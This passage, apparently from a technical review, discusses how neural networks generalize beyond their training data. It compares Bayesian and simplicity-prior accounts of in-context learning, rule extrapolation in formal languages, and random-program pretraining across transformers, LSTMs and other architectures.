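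The objection to calling the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues Bayesian applies here too, because one can find a prior for almost any behaviour after the fact. If a task can be any rule for generating sequences, every network counts as Bayesian, and the label explains nothing. This is because a network's own forecasts define a distribution over sequences, and if the prior gives that distribution a probability of 1, the posterior predictive is identical to the forecasts.

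A prior does explain something if a researcher fixes it beforehand and it correctly predicts the results of new tests. Restricting the tasks also helps. For instance, if the tasks must be linear rules with independent noise, the order of the examples can't affect the estimate, a constraint that many conceivable networks would violate.

One of the experiments can serve as such a test. The researchers tested networks trained on vectors of length 1 on tasks with shorter vectors, and the networks trained on caps of about 45 degrees or more solved these too. Someone who saw only the results on the sphere might have proposed a uniform prior over the whole sphere for the wide caps. That prior excludes shorter vectors, so it would have failed this test, while a Gaussian prior would have passed.

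Turnbull and Simon's work suggests a more specific candidate, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training tasks. In ten dimensions, the average of the vectors in a 60-degree cap has length 0.60, and their components along v have a standard deviation of only 0.08. For a 120-degree cap, the average has length 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.29, close to the values of 0 and 0.32 for the whole sphere. A learner that had picked up only the mean and covariance would hardly distinguish the 120-degree cap from the whole sphere.

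With a noise variance of 0.25 and 50 examples, this candidate predicts a squared error for the task −v of about 0.5 after training on a 60-degree cap and about 0.05 after training on a 120-degree cap, nearly all of the latter due to noise. Without noise, it predicts zero error for both caps, because a Gaussian gives every vector nonzero density. The noiseless prediction is wrong for narrow caps. The candidate could still be right if the networks treat exact outputs as slightly noisy, but that assumption would need its own test.

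### Least squares as the simpler rule

Least squares is a short formula that contains neither v nor φ, while the ideal predictor for a cap depends on both. The networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, although their error didn't reach exactly zero after ten examples. A preference for simple rules could explain the similarity.

But if the networks had a fixed preference for least squares, they should also have learned it from narrow caps, where it solves every training task once it has ten examples. The networks trained on narrow caps instead learned something more specialised, which did better than least squares on tasks inside the cap when examples were few. Before any examples, for instance, guessing the centre v of a 15-degree cap gives a squared error of at most 0.07, whereas least squares predicts zero and has an error of 1. With many examples, the network trained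 on this cap did worse than least squares even inside the cap.

A preference for simple solutions is easier to defend if training can outweigh it. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that a network adopts a more complex predictor if doing so lowers the training loss enough. Before the network sees any examples of a task from a cap, its best guess is the cap's average vector. Compared with guessing zero, this lowers the expected squared error by the square of that vector's length. In ten dimensions, the reduction is 0.37 for a 60-degree cap, 0.07 for a 90-degree cap and only 0.001 for a 120-degree cap, so the network gains almost nothing by specialising in caps wider than 120 degrees.

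The results in three dimensions fit this account less well. The average vector of a 120-degree cap then has length 0.25, so the gain is 0.06, more than 40 times as large as in ten dimensions. If the gain alone determined when networks specialise, the threshold should differ noticeably between three and ten dimensions, but it was close to 120 degrees in both. This comparison covers only the first prediction, and the difference in complexity between the two rules may also change with the number of dimensions. Still, nobody has derived the 120-degree threshold from a trade-off between loss and simplicity.

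What counts as a simple rule can also depend on the training tasks. Early in training on a 45-degree cap, the network's loss closely followed that of a network given only the component of each input along v. The network apparently started with a rule even simpler than least squares, one that ignores nine of the ten dimensions, before learning to use the others.

### What the architecture adds

Log loss does not determine a network's forecasts on prompts that could never occur in training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that these forecasts come from the architecture.

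They consider a user who writes "revert" to mean "reply". If the word never occurred with the task of drafting replies in training, strict Bayesian inference rules that task out, however many examples the user gives. A transformer, however, represents words as lists of numbers and computes a smooth function of them, so it gives the unfamiliar instruction a finite score. If the instruction counted against the right task by 20 nats and each example favoured the task by 2, ten examples would cancel the instruction and further examples would identify the task.

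Smoothness alone doesn't determine the score at a new point. Tong and colleagues construct a smooth function that is 0 at every training point and 1 at a chosen new point. For example, x²(x − 1)²/4 works for training points 0 and 1 and a new point 2. Adding a large multiple of such a function to a predictor's scores leaves its forecasts at the training points unchanged but can change the forecast at the new point as much as one likes. This strengthens the objection to priors chosen after the fact, because many different extensions fit the training data equally well.

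They also measured how closely small transformers follow one particular extension, which combines exact Bayesian calculation with instruction scores from a transformer. The tasks were modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. When an instruction's distance from a familiar one was a quarter of the typical distance between familiar instructions, the largest difference between the transformers' forecast probabilities and the extension's averaged 0.10 after 64 examples. At four times the typical distance, the average was 0.56. The extension is therefore a useful guide to the transformers' behaviour close to the training data but a poor one far from it.

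The theorem about instructions doesn't cover the caps, because it assumes that the task itself occurred in training. Tong and colleagues agree that if a task has zero prior probability, its posterior stays at zero however many examples the context contains. They suggest splitting such a task into familiar steps, but this doesn't help when the task is a single weight vector.

In a simpler type of network, we can see exactly how the architecture produces the extension. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions. For a new input x, the network predicts xᵀMc, where c is the average over the examples of input times output, and M is a matrix fixed by training. With many examples, c is close to w. Suppose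 half the training tasks point along one axis and half along another. An ideal predictor for these tasks would choose between the axes. The network uses the same M for both kinds of task, so M has to preserve both axes, and it therefore also preserves a task on the diagonal between them. The network generalizes to the diagonal because it can't represent the more specialised solution.

Kwon and colleagues prove that such a network can generalize to any combination of the training directions but not beyond them. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained full transformers on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. The networks did badly on inputs from the remaining ten dimensions, although least squares would have handled them, and restricting the weight vectors instead gave very similar results. These results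 fit the rule about combinations, but the rule can't explain why narrow caps failed, because even the narrowest cap contains ten independent directions, and their combinations cover the whole space.

### Guarantees that stop at the edge of the support

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a network close to the ideal predictor in training also does well on a different mix of tasks. Their bound on the expected squared error is

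4R √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2G.

Here R limits the size of the outputs, E is the network's excess training loss over the ideal predictor, and G is the ideal predictor's own error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If all the test tasks come from a group that made up 1% of the training tasks, χ² + 1 is 100, and its square root multiplies the effect of imperfect training by 10. If the group was absent from training, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

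Ma and colleagues also simulated tasks beyond this limit. They trained a 24-layer transformer on random curves whose coarse shape depended on coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested it with coefficients drawn from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 2. The training prior allows no coefficient above 1, so an estimate that follows it can't exceed 1, just as estimates couldn't leave the caps. The simulations measure average error, which can reveal a loss of accuracy but can't identify the prior that a network follows. Ma and colleagues list a change of support among the cases where further training may be worthwhile.

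### Functions of a different kind

The cap experiments tested networks on new linear rules, while *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on different kinds of rule from those they had trained on. The researchers trained separate transformers on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and small neural networks, then tested each transformer on all three. With enough examples, a transformer's error on an unfamiliar kind of function approached the error of the best-fitting function of the kind it had trained on.

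For a network trained on linear functions and tested on sums of squares, the best linear fit predicts zero whatever the weights are, because the inputs are as often positive as negative and so have no correlation with their squares. The error of the networks trained on linear functions or sums of squares also peaked at exactly 20 examples, the number of weights, as the error of least squares does when the data don't follow the assumed rule.

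Least squares is consistent with both these results and the cap experiments, though the two seem to conflict, because it works for every linear rule, inside or outside a cap, and for no quadratic one. The training prior allowed every linear function and nothing else, so it also accounts for the 2024 results, but it doesn't account for the success of wide caps. A general preference for short rules accounts for the wide caps but not for the 2024 results. Adding "square the inputs first" to a linear rule makes its description only slightly longer, so a network with that preference should have found the quadratic rule given enough examples.

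Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is largely confined to functions used in training, but one of their experiments shows that this limit needn't apply to every aspect of a task. They trained three networks on a linear problem whose outputs were arbitrary labels that the networks could look up among the examples. A shift between 100 and some maximum determined which labels appeared in a sequence. Networks trained with a maximum of 200 or 1,000 failed at shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, while the one trained with a maximum of 2,000 succeeded, although those labels had never appeared in its training. As with the caps, a wide enough range of training tasks allowed the network to generalize beyond that range. When the researchers replaced the linear rule behind the labels with a quadratic one, the wider range no longer helped.

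## Formal languages with one rule broken

The training distribution doesn't define an ideal continuation for a prompt that is impossible under it, so a theory of what a network should do with such a prompt must get its prior from somewhere else. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simplicity prior as the standard.

Mészáros and colleagues work with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Their main example is the language containing ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. This language has a counting rule (as many a's as b's) and an ordering rule (every a comes before every b). A network trains on strings that obey both rules and then receives a prompt such as bbaab, which breaks the ordering rule. No continuation can repair the order, but adding one a gives bbaaba, which satisfies the counting rule with three of each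 letter. They call it rule extrapolation when a network keeps following the rule that the prompt hasn't broken.

The training loss doesn't depend on what a network does after bbaab. In *Position*, their 2024 paper on models with equal loss, Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on the same language in three ways. With ordinary training, the networks balanced the letters on 44% of broken prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Adding examples of broken prompts with balanced completions raised this to 83%, and adding examples with unequal counts lowered it to 0%. The losses on ordinary strings were nearly the same, at 0.0215, 0.0199 and 0.0223 respectively. This shows only that networks with similar losses can treat broken prompts differently, and ordinary training might never find the ones produced with extra examples. But the loss can't explain the 44%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute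 to inductive bias.

### A prior that covers impossible prompts

Solomonoff's prior gives every computable sequence some weight, so no prompt is impossible under it. But it applies to a single sequence, so using it here would mean joining the training strings and the broken prompt into one, and the prompt would then count as evidence about the source. Mészáros and colleagues want to keep the prompt separate from the training strings, because in their scenario the prompt is not evidence about the model. Someone alters a language model's output until the model could never have produced it, then asks an observer how the model will continue the altered text.

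They therefore change the prior in two ways. First, each theory in it is a list of forecasts, one for every prompt, including prompts to which the theory assigns zero probability. A probability distribution over whole strings doesn't contain this information. If the first symbol is always 1, for example, the distribution doesn't determine what would follow a 0, so two lists can give every string the same probability but make opposite forecasts after a 0.

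Second, the weight of each theory depends on the training data D but not on the prompt:

P(next | prompt, D) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(next | prompt), where wᵢ ∝ 2^(−K(pᵢ)) · pᵢ(D).

K(pᵢ) is the length of the shortest program that computes all the forecasts of theory i, and pᵢ(D) is the probability theory i assigns to the training strings. If the prompt also affected the weights, bbaab would eliminate every theory that describes the training language exactly, because those theories assign it probability zero.

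The preference for short programs matters more here than in Solomonoff's original setting, where the forecasts converge on the right ones for any choice of positive weights. Here, theories that differ only on impossible prompts fit the training data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.

### Two theories about bbaab

Suppose that under two theories, a string begins with a random number of a's followed by a b. Under the balancing theory, the string then continues with whichever letter has appeared less often, until the counts are equal. Under the b-only theory, it continues with b's until there are at least as many b's as a's. Both theories predict that aaab is followed by two b's and then ends. After bbaab, the balancing theory predicts one more a, while the b-only theory predicts that the string ends immediately.

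Suppose the shortest program for the balancing theory takes 20 bits and the one for the b-only theory takes 23 bits. The weights are then in the ratio 2^(−20) to 2^(−23), or 8 to 1, so the combined forecast gives an 89% probability to the letter a and 11% to stopping. A million more training strings would leave these numbers unchanged, because each training string has the same probability under both theories.

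A third theory might balance the letters except when an a has followed a b, in which case it stops. If stating the exception takes 10 more bits, this theory gets about a thousandth of the balancing theory's weight. A simplicity prior favours keeping the unbroken rule mainly because an exception for prompts that never occur in training makes the program longer without improving its fit to the data.

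Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on a row of cells that update by an exclusive-or rule, but did not train them directly on one entry of the rule's truth table. Changing any one input of that entry reverses the output, so a method that predicts from similar examples must get that entry wrong. The transformers could still learn the correct output.

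But the argument about exceptions can't be used to choose between the balancing theory and the b-only theory, because neither contains an exception. If their lengths were swapped, the probability of an a after bbaab would drop from 89% to 11%. Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that their prior is consistent with rule extrapolation, but they don't calculate the lengths of rival theories, which are needed to predict from the prior how a network should continue a string.

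### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues tested six languages of three types. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can check a regular language. Context-free languages also require a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, and context-sensitive languages require more general memory. The researchers trained five architectures with five seeds each: transformers, LSTMs, xLSTM (an extended LSTM), Mamba (a newer design that, like an LSTM, carries a running state from symbol to symbol) and a linear model. The linear model failed to learn the languages. For the other four, the table gives the average share of broken prompts on which they followed the unbroken rule. Chance is the score of a model that gives every next symbol the same probability.

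| Language (type) | Unbroken rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's (regular) | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's (regular) | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| a's, then equally many b's (context-free) | Equal counts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
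| Nested round and square brackets (context-free) | Square brackets pair and nest | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order (context-sensitive) | Equal counts | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Paired brackets that may cross (context-sensitive) | Square brackets pair | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The transformer did best on the context-free languages and on the strings of a's, b's and c's, and it almost matched the LSTM on crossing brackets. On the regular languages, the LSTM did best or tied for first, and Mamba also beat the transformer.

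These are the highest accuracies reached during training, so a network gets full credit even if it follows the rule only briefly. The researchers chose this measure because small changes in loss can come with large changes in behaviour on broken prompts, but it makes the scores look better relative to chance. It may also partly explain why the transformers balanced a's and b's on 66% of prompts here and 44% in the earlier experiment, although the networks also differed in depth.

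The networks generated strings by always choosing the most probable next symbol. When the researchers instead sampled each symbol from the predicted probabilities, the LSTM seemed to do best overall, so the ranking depends partly on how symbols are chosen.

The transformers' low scores on regular languages are also weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar prompts, because they often broke the same rule on ordinary prompts. Their accuracy on ordinary prompts was 0.39 for the first language and 0.16 for the second, compared with 0.93 and 1.00 for the LSTM, although the test losses were almost equal. The transformers also differed greatly from one another. Their scores on broken prompts in the first language averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.46, so some must have followed the rule most of the time and others hardly ever.

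The context-free languages allow a fairer comparison. On strings of a's and b's, all four architectures followed the counting rule perfectly on ordinary prompts, but their scores on broken prompts ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. On nested brackets, the LSTM and the transformer scored almost the same on ordinary prompts (0.96 and 0.97), but on broken prompts the LSTM scored 0.54 and the transformer scored 0.98.

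### Which rule comes first in training

Mészáros and colleagues offer further evidence for a simplicity bias. As one transformer trained on the strings of a's and b's, they calculated the probability it gave to every string of eight letters. The probability was spread roughly evenly at first, then moved to strings that obey the ordering rule, and later to aaaabbbb, the one string that obeys both rules. They argue that the network learned the ordering rule first because strings that obey it are simpler to generate.

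Another explanation is that the ordering rule lowers the loss more than the counting rule does, so a learner that simply reduced its loss as quickly as possible would also be likely to learn the ordering rule first. Of the 256 strings of eight letters, 9 obey the ordering rule and 70 obey the counting rule. Compared with spreading probability evenly over all 256 strings, spreading it evenly over the 9 ordered strings lowers the loss by 4.8 bits per string, and spreading it evenly over the 70 strings that obey the counting rule lowers it by 1.9 bits. The difference is much larger for longer strings, and the training strings had up to 256 letters.

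The order of learning doesn't explain rule extrapolation either. The prompts break the ordering rule, which the network learned first, and test whether it still follows the counting rule, which it learned later. A preference for the simpler of the two rules would not by itself make a network add an a to bbaab.

### One prior and several answers

The K in the formula is defined relative to a universal computer, not a particular network, so the formula gives the same prediction for an LSTM and a transformer when the training strings and prompt are the same. It therefore can't explain why one architecture followed the bracket rule on 54% of broken prompts and the other on 98%.

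The theory could still be right as a standard that the LSTM falls short of. But a standard has to be ideal for some problem, and the problem here is to predict how an unknown language model will continue an altered prompt. The weights 2^(−K) are ideal if language models occur with those probabilities. An observer who knows that the model is a trained LSTM would predict better by using how often trained LSTMs give each continuation of such prompts. Those frequencies reflect the LSTM's inductive bias, so the best prior for this problem seems to depend on the architecture.

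Differences between seeds are easier to reconcile with a single prior. The formula averages over theories, but a trained network may settle on one. If the probability of settling on a theory were proportional to its weight, as Mingard and colleagues found for image classifiers, about eight in nine networks would add an a to bbaab in the illustration and the rest would end the string there. Such sampling can't explain systematic differences between architectures.

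An earlier paper, *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020), found even sharper differences. It trained networks on four examples in which a string such as aaaabaaaa maps to b. Both "output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol" fit these examples. On strings of other lengths, convolutional networks, which process short stretches of neighbouring symbols, followed the fifth-symbol rule in all 100 runs. Transformers never followed the fifth-symbol rule consistently, and 69% of them followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly.

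In another task, the only training example mapped a string of 40 a's to 40 b's. Given strings of other lengths, almost all the LSTMs wrote as many b's as there were a's, while almost all the transformers wrote 40 b's every time. But on the broken prompts of Mészáros and colleagues, transformers kept the counts equal more often than LSTMs did. So we can't assume that counting is always the simple option, even for one architecture.

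### Short programs for a transformer

One reply is to measure simplicity separately for each architecture. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can compare positions in a string but can't do general arithmetic with them. Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

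They tested this by training transformers on short inputs and then giving them longer ones. Counting from one number to another, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string of distinct symbols all have short RASP-L programs, and the transformers succeeded at these tasks on the longer inputs. Addition, copying strings with repeated symbols and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd) don't have short programs, and the transformers failed at them on the longer inputs.

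The researchers then changed the parity task so that the network wrote down the running parity as it went along. Each step then needs only a short program, and every network trained on inputs of up to 40 bits solved inputs of 50. Intermediate steps didn't always help. In the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they added steps that look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program, and performance got worse. These changes are stronger evidence than the original list of tasks, because the measure of simplicity predicted their effects.

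Mészáros and colleagues suggest that parity also explains the results on the regular languages, both of which require an even number of a's. An LSTM can track this with one bit of memory that flips at every a, while a transformer has no comparably short method. This explanation also fits the transformers' failures on ordinary prompts, since a rule that is hard to represent is hard to learn.

Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments tested a transformer on inputs that could not occur in training. The transformer received 20 bits and had to output 1 only if all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. When tested with a 0 among those five, the transformer was always right. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data ignores the last five bits, so it gives the wrong answer. A one-line RASP-L program gives the right answer by searching the whole input for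 a 0, and it would have to be more complicated to ignore five positions.

The result doesn't hold for multilayer perceptrons, the type of network used in the Boolean experiments, so the measure seems specific to transformers. But it doesn't cover everything transformers learn. Zhou and colleagues note that RASP-L is poorly suited to numerical algorithms such as linear regression, which involve arithmetic on large vectors and matrices.

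*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) connects failures on longer inputs to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" for small numbers but always gives 5 for larger ones, so any finite set of small sums fits both. All the models the paper tested were nearly perfect on familiar inputs, but their accuracy collapsed outside that range. Plus is simpler to a person because quus has an exception, but for a transformer without a short program for addition, a rule that works only for familiar lengths may be simpler.

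Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mészáros and colleagues compare RASP-L programs for rival continuations of bbaab. This would be difficult because there is probably no efficient way to find the shortest RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues add that one transformer layer can sometimes carry out several lines of a program, so program length is only a rough measure of what is simple for a transformer.

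*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a learner always choosing the simplest program in a related language, C-RASP, would identify the true rule from the correct labels for all strings up to a finite length. For the simpler of two classes of rules, this length grows at most with the square of the precision of the rule's constants. The guarantee requires labels for every string up to that length, including those that break a rule. A network trained only on valid strings of a's and b's gets no labels for invalid ones, so longer training strings don't determine what it should do after bbaab.

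### What a relative measure costs the norm

On familiar inputs, the choice of description language makes little difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a standard result about a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further examples from the same distribution is at most

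(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of the true rule in bits. With L = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. In a language that makes the rule twice as long, it is 1.4%. But the learner may choose a different rule in the second language, and the bound applies only to the training distribution. On impossible prompts, the two rules can disagree completely.

Yang and colleagues also explain how a preference for simplicity can lead to the wrong rule. They compared a model that sees all its previous working with one that sees only the current subproblem. The first model can represent the correct rule, but it may learn a shorter one that also fits the training data, such as copying a value that happens to equal the answer. It failed on problems whose working was only modestly longer than in training, while the restricted model remained accurate on much longer ones.

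Measuring simplicity relative to the architecture makes the theory more accurate as a description but weaker as a norm. If we judge an LSTM by what is simple for an LSTM, and a transformer by what is simple for a transformer, both networks could be ideal while giving opposite answers to the same prompt. Neither answer would count as a mistake, even though a norm is supposed to distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

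It is also unclear how specific a measure of simplicity should be. A single measure for all transformers would miss differences between depths and training settings, but using a separate measure for each combination would leave little to predict. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires the brackets to nest correctly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they disagreed on strings with equal counts and incorrect nesting. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed. Weight decay favoured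 the counting rule in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule in those with two.

The best evidence for a shared measure comes from English grammar. English speakers turn "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front, rather than the first auxiliary, "can". *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports experiments in which the training sentences fitted both this main-verb rule and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. Transformers trained to predict every word applied the main-verb rule to about 75% of new sentences on which the rules differ. Those with other training objectives did worse, although nearly all were close to perfect on familiar sentences. A recurrent network trained to predict every word also favoured the main-verb rule.

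The paper explains this by comparing grammars on both their simplicity and their fit to the data. A grammar with nested phrases may be simpler when the grammar has to account for every word, even though moving the first auxiliary looks simpler on its own. Transformers tended to follow the main-verb rule when the nested grammar had the higher posterior probability. This probability doesn't depend on any network's architecture, so a network's answer could in principle be wrong by this measure. However, it does depend on which grammars the researchers compare and how they encode them.

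Mészáros and colleagues conjecture that networks trained to approximate their ideal predictor would extrapolate rules better than ordinary networks, but they leave testing this to future work.

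## Training tasks designed to carry a simplicity prior

Mészáros and colleagues judged networks that had each learned a single language against a simplicity prior. Researchers can also build a simplicity prior into the training data by generating tasks at random so that simple ones are more common. They can then train several architectures on the same tasks to see how much of the behaviour depends on the network.

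### Random programs as training data

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random computer programs to predict each symbol from the earlier ones. The programs ran on BrainPhoque, a universal machine whose seven instructions move a pointer along a memory tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer, form loops and append the number to the output. Whenever the machine reached the end of its program, it drew another instruction, with all seven equally likely. It stopped after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols.

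Shorter programs are more probable, as in Solomonoff's prior. A program that needs only its first k instructions has a probability of 7^(−k). For example, four instructions are enough to print the symbol 1 forever (raise the number to 1, open a loop, print, close the loop), and one random program in 2,401 begins with those four. A particular series of ten instructions begins only one program in about 282 million. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, so most ten-instruction series never occurred in its training.

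To link training to prediction, Grau-Moya and colleagues use Ortega and colleagues' result that minimising log loss leads to the posterior predictive. They also prove that the frequencies in the sampled outputs converge on the prior defined by the machine and its limits, and that this prior approaches Solomonoff's as the limits grow. A network with enough capacity and perfect training would then approach Solomonoff's predictor, though they call these assumptions unrealistic. With the limits fixed, the prior gives no weight to sequences that no program can print within 1,000 steps.

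They also prove that the instructions needn't be equally likely. Any computable sampling rule gives a universal prior if every finite program has some probability and that probability shrinks to zero as programs grow. The new prior is the standard one for a different universal machine. In practice, reweighting the instructions raised the share of sampled programs with interesting output from 0.02% under uniform sampling to 2.5%. The proof also means that universality restricts very little which programs are common. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) accordingly describes the ideal learner for such data as having a prior over the possible machines in addition to each machine's prior over programs.

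### Five architectures and one training prior

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks and two kinds of recurrent network with an external memory, each in three sizes. Larger networks predicted the program outputs better. All the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, calculated from the program that generated each sequence. Beating this bound is an achievement because the networks weren't given those programs, but the bound is too loose to show how close they came to the ideal.

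Success on these data doesn't show which prior a network relies on. The network could have learned from the training frequencies that short programs are common, even with no preference of its own, or it could make the same forecasts because it strongly prefers short programs, without having learned those frequencies.

Differences between architectures are more informative, because all the networks had the same training prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on program outputs, then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, and on Markov chains in which the number of relevant past symbols varies. Transformers did best on the algorithmic tasks, though the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs did best on the Markov chains. On program outputs of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers deteriorated rapidly and LSTMs held up best. The training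 prior can't explain why the ranking changes with the test, so the architecture or the way it learns must be responsible.

That still doesn't identify a simplicity prior in either architecture. A transformer may do badly on long sequences because it wasn't trained on those positions, whichever functions are simple for it. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the bias of random networks towards simple functions should help when data are limited, but they didn't vary that bias.

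### Which programs are useful to learn from

Later experiments with program-generated data suggest that how likely each program is to appear matters a great deal. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque. One set of programs came from a fixed prior that favours short ones. The others came from a second network, the generator, which learned to propose programs whose output fitted what the first network had recently been learning. Both methods drew on the same space of programs and differed only in how often each program appeared.

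The researchers then tested the networks on text, images, music and speech, none of which had been used to train the weights. With more computing power, the networks trained on the fixed prior improved their predictions much more slowly than those trained with the generator. The researchers also tested in-context learning on six tasks, including reversing a string and adding numbers. The networks trained with the generator improved on all six as they saw more examples, and reached almost 100% accuracy on three. Those trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of in-context learning. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so larger ones might behave differently.

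The fixed prior was slow partly because a short program can still be rare. The language had 18 instructions and an end marker. One program that prints 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on has six instructions plus the end marker, so its probability is 19^(−7), or about one in 900 million. A sample of 164 million programs from the fixed prior contained no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic sequences, while the generator produced examples of all four within 512 rounds of training. A network trained on a simplicity prior therefore practises only on the very simplest programs, unless the dataset is enormous.

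A random neural network can replace the random program. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random symbols through LSTMs with random weights, sometimes several times over, and trained transformers on the output. The training prior came from the inductive bias of another architecture. Without training on real data, the transformers predicted Wikipedia text, a German book and computer code better than a Markov model fitted to the same context. They did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial sources. One of these consisted of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, which a short program can generate.

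Bloem also trained on outputs from the universal machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues, but data generated by LSTMs worked better. This may be because LSTMs run faster on graphics processors, which allows more computation per sample, or because their bias suits natural language. Bloem's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but both are compatible with a network learning whatever regularities its data contain, simple or not.

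*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a more targeted approach, which searches for a data-generating program that prepares a transformer for a chosen dataset. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave a transformer random programs as input and trained it to execute them step by step. It then correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication, although these differed substantially from the random ones. A prior over programs matters much less in this setting because the network is given the rule and doesn't have to infer it.

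### The same tasks for four architectures

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) directly compared multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers by training 430 networks. These networks adapted to each new task by changing their weights, unlike networks that adapt through their context. The researchers used meta-training, which adjusts the starting weights and the size of each weight's updates until a single step of gradient descent on a few examples gives good predictions for the rest of the task. The starting weights then hold the preferences learned from the training tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures on each task from random starting weights.

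The concept-learning tasks come closest to a simplicity prior. Sixteen objects differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and a random grammar generated logical formulas such as "feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1". Longer formulas take more random choices, so each particular one tends to be rarer. The network saw labels for some of the objects and had to predict whether others fitted the formula. Convolutional networks received the objects only as pictures, while other networks received them either as pictures or as four bits each.

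With five labelled examples, accuracy after 200 steps from random weights ranged from 64% to 73% across architectures and formats. After meta-training, it ranged from 82% to 86%. With ten examples, the spread fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.2, but the scores were close to 95%, which left little room for differences. The five-example scores were well below the maximum, and their spread still shrank by about two thirds. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the networks made the same predictions, and Bencomo and colleagues didn't compare them with the exact posterior. But the results show that quite different architectures can acquire almost equally useful preferences from the same tasks.

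In the harder Omniglot experiment, a network had to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after five examples of each, so guessing would give 5% accuracy. From random weights, convolutional networks reached 74% and transformers only 12%. Meta-training raised these figures to 95% and 90%, nearly closing the gap. But LSTMs rose only from 8% to 26%, so their gap to the convolutional networks widened slightly. Having plenty of suitable training tasks did not make up for the LSTMs' great difficulty in learning from them.

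### Remainders after division by larger numbers

In the third experiment, each task was to use slightly noisy examples to predict the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden number, the modulus. Networks trained on odd moduli up to 40 had mean squared errors between 0.9 and 2.5 when given 20 examples from an even modulus. Networks that started from random weights had errors between 5 and 35 after ten training steps. The trained networks had therefore learned something that carried over to moduli between those in training.

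They failed when trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on moduli from 21 to 40. The table gives mean squared errors for networks that received the numbers as images and saw 20 examples.

| Architecture | Meta-trained: moduli 1–20 | Meta-trained: moduli 21–40 | Random start, ten steps: moduli 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.22 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.29 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
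| LSTM | 0.07 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

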